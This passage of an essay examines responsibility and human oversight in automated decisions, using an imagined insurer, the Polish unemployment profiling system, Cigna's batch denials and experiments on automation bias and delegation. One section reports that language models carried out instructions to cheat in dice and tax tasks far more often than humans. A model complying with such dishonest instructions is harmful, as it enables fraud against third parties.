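- People must have good grounds for thinking that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing moral considerations.
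- They should keep making enough hard choices themselves to preserve their ability to do so.
- They should discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency.

If serious harm follows that nobody expected, he suggests that a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making an individual liable.

Ezio Di Nucci, whose ideas Porter drew on, objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget between treatments must answer for the result just as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing an arbitrator can be blameless even when the arbitrator's decision is open to criticism. He also thinks nobody should have blamed the managers for a tragic choice in the first place. This is a good reason to be gentle with them, but they must still explain why they chose this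 machine and what they set it to prioritize. A family that lost a relative might want that explanation even if they don't want anyone to resign.

It is also hard to say which choices are tragic. Danaher thinks that many decisions about scarce resources qualify, and an insurer with a limited budget could describe almost any refusal that way. One test is whether more information would resolve the conflict. If two patients cannot climb stairs and only one ground-floor room is free, a call to the clinic will confirm that both need it. But when the system stops one woman's payments on day 14, and the insurer can afford another week, the insurer could find out what to do by making the same call. Danaher's argument does not cover her case, which is an ordinary mistake.

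Danaher's view also conflicts with the argument from auditing. Programmers have to specify how a system should balance competing ideas of fairness, and some defenders of algorithms welcome this because it brings hidden compromises into the open. Danaher answers that designers can build a system that leaves the balance obscure, and that this is sometimes better because it spares people the burden. But if nobody can tell how the system weighs competing obligations, it is hard to see how anyone could satisfy his own condition that it weighs them. A hospital might reasonably shield a doctor from the details of each trade-off, but it would still need somebody to examine them.

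### Learning from mistakes without blame

Safety specialists have a more practical reason to avoid blaming individuals. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

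In 1976 the American aviation regulator and NASA set up a national reporting system. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

The same reasoning applies outside aviation. Often the only person who knows about a near miss is the one who caused it. If she expects punishment, she will probably keep quiet, and the next person will face the same confusing chart or badly labelled bottle. Blaming one person can also hide wider problems. In *To Err Is Human* (2000), the US Institute of Medicine attributed most medical errors to faulty systems and working conditions.

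Amy Edmondson found some evidence for this when she compared eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but they had higher recorded error rates. Interviews and observation suggested that nurses in these teams were more willing to talk about errors, while nurses elsewhere feared the consequences. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a manager who punishes every recorded error may see fewer errors recorded and learn less about her patients.

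At the insurer, a reviewer who realises she has sent someone home too early should be able to say so without losing her job. The argument gives much less protection to a manager who knowingly keeps a harmful limit to save money, because she hasn't made a mistake that she might be afraid to report. A reporting system also depends on personal commitment more than its defenders sometimes acknowledge, since someone has to care enough about the outcome to report her own mistake, and someone else has to read the report and change something.

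### Making an agency justify its system

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee each decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do, partly because people are poor at the oversight expected of them. Green would place the main burden on the institution, before it uses the system.

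Green proposes two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it would also need empirical evidence that they can do what it expects of them. In the second, the agency would submit its justification for democratic review, and it could adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

If the insurer were a public body, it could not simply promise that a trained employee would check every discharge. It might have to give its reviewers 200 old files, including 20 in which the system had ended the stay too soon, allow them the usual two minutes per file and publish how many of the 20 they caught. If they caught only four, the agency would have to change the reviewers' job or abandon the system. A public hearing might also bring in physiotherapists, who would know to ask whether patients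 could manage stairs.

Letting people outside an agency decide whether its reasons are good enough is considerably better than putting a person at the end of the process and blaming her when it fails. It also answers some of Finer's worries about officials who rely on their own consciences. A private insurer has no equivalent democratic body to judge its reasons, though a regulator could ask for the same evidence.

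But those who approve a system see it in general terms, before it has decided anyone's case. Even a well-founded approval does not help a patient in the clinic on day 13 whom the system is about to send home too early. It could even make her position worse, if the agency answers her complaint by saying that the public has already agreed to the system.

### When people follow the procedure and it fails

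Bratus and Shubina (2015), in *Computerization, Discretion, Freedom*, argue that institutions depend on the discretion of front-line staff much more than they realise. Like Winograd, they expect software to fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and add that someone nearby then has to deal with the case.

They describe a hospital that kept its drugs in computer-controlled dispensers. When a nurse went to get medicine for a critically ill patient, the dispenser displayed "Printer not available" and its keyboard did not respond. After a failed software upgrade, network messages had overwhelmed the machine. The hospital had prepared for a breakdown by stocking an emergency cart for patients whose hearts had stopped, but the cart lacked the drugs this patient needed to prevent cardiac arrest. Staff found some of them on top of another dispenser, a runner brought more from the pharmacy,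 and the patient improved.

Nurses and emergency doctors had raised safety concerns about the dispensing system beforehand, and the hospital had dismissed them as obstructive. Afterwards, some people there concluded that the system was safe because staff had coped and no harm had followed. The nurses began to hoard drugs. Even a hospital that audited its dispensers very well might have recorded this only as missing stock, when it was a sign that the people closest to patients no longer trusted the system.

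In another case, in 2009, Joe Bugajski went with severe breathing problems to a hospital that shared electronic records with his allergist. Staff asked him for his medical history 11 times and typed in his answers, but by his account nobody read the allergist's report. An intensive care nurse spent over an hour finding and correcting entries in his record. When his medicine was wearing off and she could not find a prescription, she ran to get a doctor to authorise it. The other staff may well have completed every step the software required.

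Bratus and Shubina call the computer a "zero-discretion bureaucrat". Staff can quietly skip a pointless box on a paper form, but a program may not let them continue until they fill it in. Weber's civil servant could at least object to a superior before obeying. An employee who cannot reach anyone with the power to change the program has no such chance. Bratus and Shubina fear that she will learn to feel helpless, and they suggest that managers treat workarounds as an early warning that a system is damaging the work.

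They acknowledge the opposing belief that strict rules do more good than harm on average, because people often use discretion badly. Their two cases cannot refute this belief, since they chose ones in which working around the system helped. A nurse who hoards drugs may leave another ward without them. The New York judges had plenty of discretion, and many seem to have used it to jail the wrong people.

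The two kinds of evidence are easier to reconcile if we distinguish weighing facts from finding them. The judges and the program assessed risk largely from the same kind of records, and the program did it better. The intensive care nurse helped Bugajski because she found out things that the system had lost or never used. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that statistical formulas generally predict behaviour at least as well as clinicians do, allowed an exception like this. A formula may correctly predict every week that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl also warned that clinicians find such exceptions too often and abandon the formula when they should trust it.

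An insurer could use this distinction to decide how much discretion to give its staff. It might let the clinic's physiotherapist extend a stay by a week on her own authority if she records a fact the system did not have, such as "She lives up two flights of stairs and cannot climb them", rather than only an opinion, such as "I think she needs longer". The insurer could read these notes every month to check whether any physiotherapist was favouring her friends, and add a question about stairs to the admission form if enough notes mentioned them. The physiotherapist would still need the authority to extend stays for patients whose difficulties the new form did not cover.

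## Does automation weaken people's sense of responsibility?

Winograd argued that working with rule-based programs makes people care less about results. Researchers have since tested similar claims with simulated drones, dice and imaginary jobs in a bank. Their findings suggest that a lack of choice weakens people's sense of responsibility more reliably than working with a machine does.

### The moral buffer

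Mary Cummings, who taught aeronautics at MIT, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. She was thinking mainly of weapons such as missiles, which an officer can redirect from over 1,000 miles away without ever seeing the people they kill. Cummings compared this with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, compared with 35 percent when they could not.

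Cummings thought computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility beyond the effect of distance. People tend to treat a complicated program as if it had a will of its own, as when pilots ask of their cockpit automation, "Why did it do that?", and they can then blame it. People also make less effort in a group than alone, and the computer may come to seem like another member of the group. Her example was APACHE, a hospital system that helps to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but she feared that, because it was usually accurate, overworked staff might start to feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support.

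Cummings presented this as a possibility and did not report any doctor reacting this way. Milgram's participants were obeying a person, so his results cannot show how people respond to a computer's recommendation. She also cited interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. But someone can blame a computer and still feel fully responsible for having relied on it.

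### Overseers with only one option

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when a computer narrows their choices. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, the drone had a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. The participant then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of them. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

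In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, the drone crashed no matter what the participant did. Participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also thought they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. Having two options instead of six made no detectable difference. The effect of having only one option was large. By a rough calculation from the published test statistic, the number of options accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in how participants ranked on felt responsibility.

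The group with one option was also the only one that decided more accurately. That design prevents the most crashes, but organisations often employ an overseer so that somebody will be responsible. Giving the overseer two options preserves the feeling of responsibility, but it did not detectably improve accuracy in this experiment. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight where the safest design leaves the human nothing meaningful to decide.

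The trade-off is probably less severe outside the laboratory. The simulated AI made no mistakes in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, so a participant with only one option could hardly go wrong. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the only action that worked, the restriction would have caused crashes that an attentive person might have prevented.

The participants with one option were probably also not wrong to feel less responsible, since nobody could have saved the drone in the last round. Those with several options felt more responsible, presumably because they thought another choice might have worked. So an interface can make people feel more responsible without giving them more control. An insurer could exploit this by offering its reviewer two buttons, "confirm" and "confirm with comment". Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which they say should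 not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

Their paper is inconsistent about whether participants shifted responsibility to the machine. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between the groups, but the results section reports a statistically significant difference between the groups with one and six options. The difference is small, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation by the same calculation, and its direction is unclear because the paper reports only that the ratings "varied more" with one option. The experiment therefore gives little support to Cummings's idea that people feel less responsible because they treat the computer as the one in charge.

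*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that participants with one option also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. These differences grew over the rounds, although most people finished in about 40 minutes, whereas an insurance reviewer might confirm recommendations for years. The paper also mentions a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to influence the decisions again. Winograd did not predict this reaction. The officers had lost their authority but evidently still cared about some of the results, though it is unclear whether this was for the customers' sake or their own.

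How responsible people say they are may also differ from their sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by their own action. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets act as drone operators with AI assistance. The cadets reported less responsibility when they interacted with the AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations. A questionnaire alone could therefore miss some of automation's effect on people's sense of agency.

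### Asking a machine to cheat

People might feel less responsible and still behave just as well. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour directly by giving people a chance to cheat for money. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

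Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
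| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how openly a person has to ask for the lie. To cheat with rules, a participant must write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid spelling out what the machine will do. Like a participant writing rules, the manager who set the insurer's 14-day limit had to write down the number. If she had told a learned system to reduce the cost of each stay, she could have sent patients home just as early without choosing a number of days. So the explicit rules that Winograd criticised may discourage some misconduct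 that newer systems make easier. But even participants who wrote rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

The 15 percent figure partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But the researchers also analysed the numbers that participants or their machines reported, and their main findings held.

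It is less certain that a weaker sense of responsibility caused the cheating. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. People also did not behave very differently when they could delegate to another person. In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for detectably more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their earnings and humans to declare 85.0 percent.

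When told to cheat as much as possible, however, people carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent with the dice. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, an organisation that replaces staff with software may lose some people who would have refused a bad instruction. At the insurer, a manager who wanted patients out early would need her reviewers to go along, and some might not.

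### Handing over a decision to avoid blame

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to transfer to someone else. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT gave them no practical help and made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 percent chose it, and they transferred significantly less money. In a control condition, the researchers had an ordinary computer program do the same job, to isolate the effect of seeming to share the decision with an AI.

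Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a more generous disposition did so more often than selfish ones. This makes it less likely that the people who involved it were simply meaner to begin with. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. These results fit Cummings's hypothesis better than the drone experiment does, since people seem to have looked for a moral buffer when they wanted to keep money for themselves.

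Avoiding blame is only one reason to delegate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which people could let a language model play social games for them. They delegated about a quarter of decisions in a cooperation game and just over half of decisions about whether to trust another player. People who delegated also didn't have to write a justification, so some may have delegated to avoid defending a selfish choice and others just to avoid the effort of writing.

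People can also use other people as moral buffers. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants picked someone to make donations for them. They tended to pick whoever would donate the least, and donations fell. The article's own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents made people cooperate more in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. So delegation does not always make people more selfish, and it may help when people need to commit in advance to doing their share.

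### How observers assign blame

People who hand a decision to an AI to escape blame may still be blamed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. In each, participants read about two team members who processed bank loans together and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. The story didn't show who was at fault. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

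When participants judged someone else's mistake, they gave the human employee about 65 points out of 100 if the partner was an AI and about 51 if the partner was another person. The result was similar for a minor filing error. When they imagined making the mistake themselves, the effect was usually smaller but in the same direction. In the first study, for example, they took 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Across the studies, the difference ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to fairly large.

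This seems to contradict Cummings, but the slider only measures how participants divide responsibility. A participant could feel less responsible overall when working with an AI and still take a larger share, because the AI seems unsuitable to share responsibility with. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies (publish their analysis plan in advance), although they later made their data public.

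*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a more direct test of total responsibility, an experiment in which observers in the United States, Japan and Germany judged military decisions. They held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans, and they were also willing to hold the AI itself responsible. Most people apparently do not share the philosophers' view that a machine's decision can leave nobody to blame. The philosophers may still be right, since observers may blame people unfairly, as Elish's accident cases suggest they do.

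Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation also helps to reconcile their results with the drone experiment, since in both cases people assigned responsibility partly according to how much choice they thought someone had. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants thought the human had more freedom to choose than the AI, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. The imaginary loan officers seemed free to question their AI partner, while the drone overseers with one option could see that they had little freedom to act.

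An insurance reviewer with only a "confirm" button may therefore feel little responsibility, because she knows how little she can do. But a patient told that "a human reviewer approved the decision" is likely to imagine someone who read the file and could have said no, and so may hold her responsible. Researchers could test this by showing some observers the reviewer's screen and telling others only that she approved the decision.

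### What a field study would have to show

Most of these experiments used online volunteers working for small sums. A participant who cheated completely in the dice experiment gained 25 cents, and no real drone crashed. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. The experiments could exaggerate how easily responsibility weakens, because people may care less when nothing serious depends on them. They could also understate it, because volunteers with no career to protect and no patients to face had less reason than a real employee to shift blame to a machine.

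None of the studies measured commitment to a result in Winograd's sense either. They measured how responsible participants felt after a bad outcome, whether participants lied for money, or whom they blamed. The committed employee at the insurer calls the clinic on day 12, before anything has gone wrong. Someone might make that call routinely and feel very little, while another person feels terrible after every fall but never calls.

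A large insurer could test whether automation weakens reviewers' sense of responsibility by randomly assigning its review teams to different ways of working for a year. One group would decide the length of patients' stays without seeing a recommendation. Another would see the system's recommendation and the whole file, and could extend a stay. A third would see only the recommendation and a "confirm" button. All would have the same number of cases and the same time for each, since otherwise a busy reviewer could look indifferent. Researchers would record how often reviewers contacted a clinic, raised a problem with a superior or checked on a patient afterwards. A clinician outside the teams would have to check the discharges so that no patient was sent home unsafely because of the study.

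The third group would almost certainly do less for patients during that year because its members could do less. The results would be more informative after the insurer gave every team the full file and the authority to extend stays. If the reviewers who had only pressed "confirm" soon called clinics as often as their colleagues did, automation would have limited what they could do without making them care less. If they still did not call the clinics months later, Winograd would have been right about what such work does to people, and restoring their authority would not be enough to undo the effect.

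## Can the person who approves a decision change it?

Organisations that automate decisions often have a person approve them at the end of the process. Her approval commits her to a decision only if she could have decided otherwise. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers with a single option could see that they had no real choice. A lack of choice is harder to see in an ordinary office, where a reviewer may have an override button but no time to work out when to use it.

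### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The approver has causal power if she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while university admissions staff who use software to assess applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default. The insurance reviewer would therefore need a way to extend a patient's stay and a payments department that acts on the extension. An unattractive option can still be real, such as stopping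 a production line when doing so is very expensive.

She also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to notice a problem and know what would help. An insurer could meet this condition by showing her the whole file, including the physiotherapist's notes, telling her where the system tends to fail, and letting her phone the clinic.

Self-control means that the person overseeing a system can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion or boredom can prevent this. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Self-control therefore depends partly on whoever plans the shifts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with research on job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

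Finally, the reviewer has to want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use his power to mark down applicants of colour. More often, the job itself gives the reviewer conflicting goals, as when a personnel manager must pick the best candidates and also check the selection software for unfairness. An insurer can't make its reviewer care about patients, but it can avoid paying her a bonus for short hospital stays.

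Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility. A reviewer who could easily have extended the stay, and didn't bother, is responsible for the result even though her oversight was ineffective. The fourth condition brings their account close to what Winograd meant by commitment. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given job requires. This makes it hard for an employer to decide how many minutes to allow for each case.

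### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a program calculated each person's group from 24 pieces of information, some from an interview at the job centre. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. About 30 percent of people were placed in the third group, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and local offices had little to offer them.

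The government originally intended the program to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse its result. This formally gave them some causal power over the decision, but according to early statistics, they changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

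The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the system was nearly always right. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Their staff are unlikely to have agreed with it 99 times out of 100.

But the figure may understate the clerks' influence. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer made the final decision, while in others staff used it as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted a decision to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who picked a different answer from the list might have changed someone's group without recording an override. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology influenced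 how far clerks could oversee it. Earlier research had mostly focused on the reviewers' own thinking.

In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data it could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019. The court's reason did not concern the clerks' power to override the system, so the ruling left open whether that power was real when they used it so rarely.

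### Seconds per case at Cigna

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX program checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

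Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if each claim had received ten minutes. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor had apparently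 considered the records and still decided poorly, so more time for review would not have solved the whole problem.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It declined to give further details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed such claims. He defended PXDX as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

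Muney's defence has some force, because comparing two codes with a list may not need a doctor. But then the denial letter should not have carried a doctor's signature, which suggested to patients that somebody had exercised medical judgement. The company also had little reason to expect to hear about mistakes, since it estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal. When it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, which many people will pay rather than dispute.

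A committee of the US Congress later wrote to Cigna, ProPublica reported. The committee cited figures showing that about 80 percent of refusals to approve treatment in advance were overturned on appeal. It said that if PXDX denials were similar, policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should cover. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of mistakes among all denials may be much lower. Two Cigna members also sued in California, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine. They claim Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, while Cigna says it uses the technology to verify codes.

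### What an override rate can show

Suppose an insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong and reviewers override 60. If every override is right, the reviewers correct a fifth of the errors, and 240 patients still get the wrong decision. The real reduction is probably smaller, because reviewers also make mistakes. If 45 of the overrides correct an error and the other 15 replace a good decision with a bad one, 270 wrong decisions remain, a tenth fewer than without review.

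If the insurer told the public about the 60 overrides as evidence that people are in charge, no one could judge that claim without also knowing about the 300 wrong decisions. The reviewers cannot supply that figure, since they approved most of those decisions. To estimate it, the insurer could ask experienced clinicians to decide a random 500 cases again without seeing the system's recommendations. They should find about 15 wrong decisions, enough for a rough estimate of the total.

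Reviewers are also limited by time. A reviewer who confirms four hundred decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. For comparison, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors took about nine minutes to work through a written case.

| Time per case | Total for 10,000 cases | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | Click |
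| 72 seconds | 200 hours | Read the recommendation and a short summary |
| 9 minutes | 1,500 hours | Work through the file |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 hours | Read the file and phone the clinic |

Few insurers would pay for a 20-minute review of every case, but they could choose the cases that need one. Suppose 1,000 of the patients live alone, and 200 of the 300 errors concern them. Reviewing only those 1,000 cases for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours. If the reviewers caught three-quarters of the 200 errors, they would correct 150, half of the total, in less than a quarter of the time it would take to review every case for nine minutes. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that help a reviewer. But nobody would review the other 9,000 patients' cases, and 100 of those patients would get a wrong decision.

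### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even reviewers with enough time may follow a machine's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it doesn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An insurer should expect fewer corrections if its reviewers can confirm a decision with one click but must fill in a two-page form to extend a patient's stay.

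Several recent experiments have tested doctors who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using such models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

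The doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably larger. The doctors had over 12 minutes per case, had been trained in the technology and were free to ignore it. About 70 percent of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

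No hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong half the time, and it is unclear which way that error rate biases the result. A doctor who sees several strange recommendations in an hour may become suspicious, while one who has seen hundreds of good ones may stop checking them, a habit psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when doctors defer to a language model. They had 46 doctors in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer with its sources. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

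In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, so they didn't always defer to the model. They kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported, so harder questions could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a reference can make a bad recommendation more persuasive as well as easier to check.

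Other kinds of explanation have similar limits. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect.

Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

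*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that they gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start, so the figure does not show how often pathologists kept a correct judgement when the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The pathologists changed a wrong judgement to a right one only 29 times, so switching to the AI's view introduced more errors than it corrected.

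### Whether newer work confirms Green's review

Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as European data-protection law does, and others insist that officials keep their discretion, as a Canadian directive does. Green argues that people are poor at overseeing algorithms, both following bad advice and overriding good advice, and he found that remedies such as training have inconsistent effects. He therefore proposes that agencies justify their algorithms in advance.

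The newer experiments largely confirm this. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice, and experience did not fully protect the radiologists. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports more evidence on the other half of Green's complaint, that people reject good advice. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that people distrust algorithmic advice in about three-quarters of the studies on the subject, and that highly trained experts distrust it most.

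But doctors with AI often outperform doctors without it. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which this was true whether the doctor consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion. So the AI helps the reviewer considerably, even though the reviewer may do little to make the AI more accurate.

These experiments also tested only how well doctors weigh the facts of a written case, not whether they would find facts the system lacked, as the intensive care nurse did for Joe Bugajski. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to reviewers who check a recommendation against the file it was based on, as many have to.

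### When reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers have sometimes done much better. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of a risk score that helps child-welfare staff decide which reports to investigate. Results were better when staff could consider additional information and override the score. According to the summary, this works more easily where people have experience of making such decisions without the system. An employer may slowly lose this advantage by replacing experienced staff with newcomers who have only worked with the score.

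It may also help if reviewers form an opinion before they see the machine's output. Someone who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it, so Sterz and colleagues mention proposals for this order. The dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues worked this way, which may partly explain why they kept their correct answer in nearly two-thirds of the cases where the model was wrong. Working in this order takes longer, and users like it less.

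A system can also flag the cases that need a person. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. The method restricts the reviewer's options, as in the drone experiment, but leaves her a real choice in the cases she sees.

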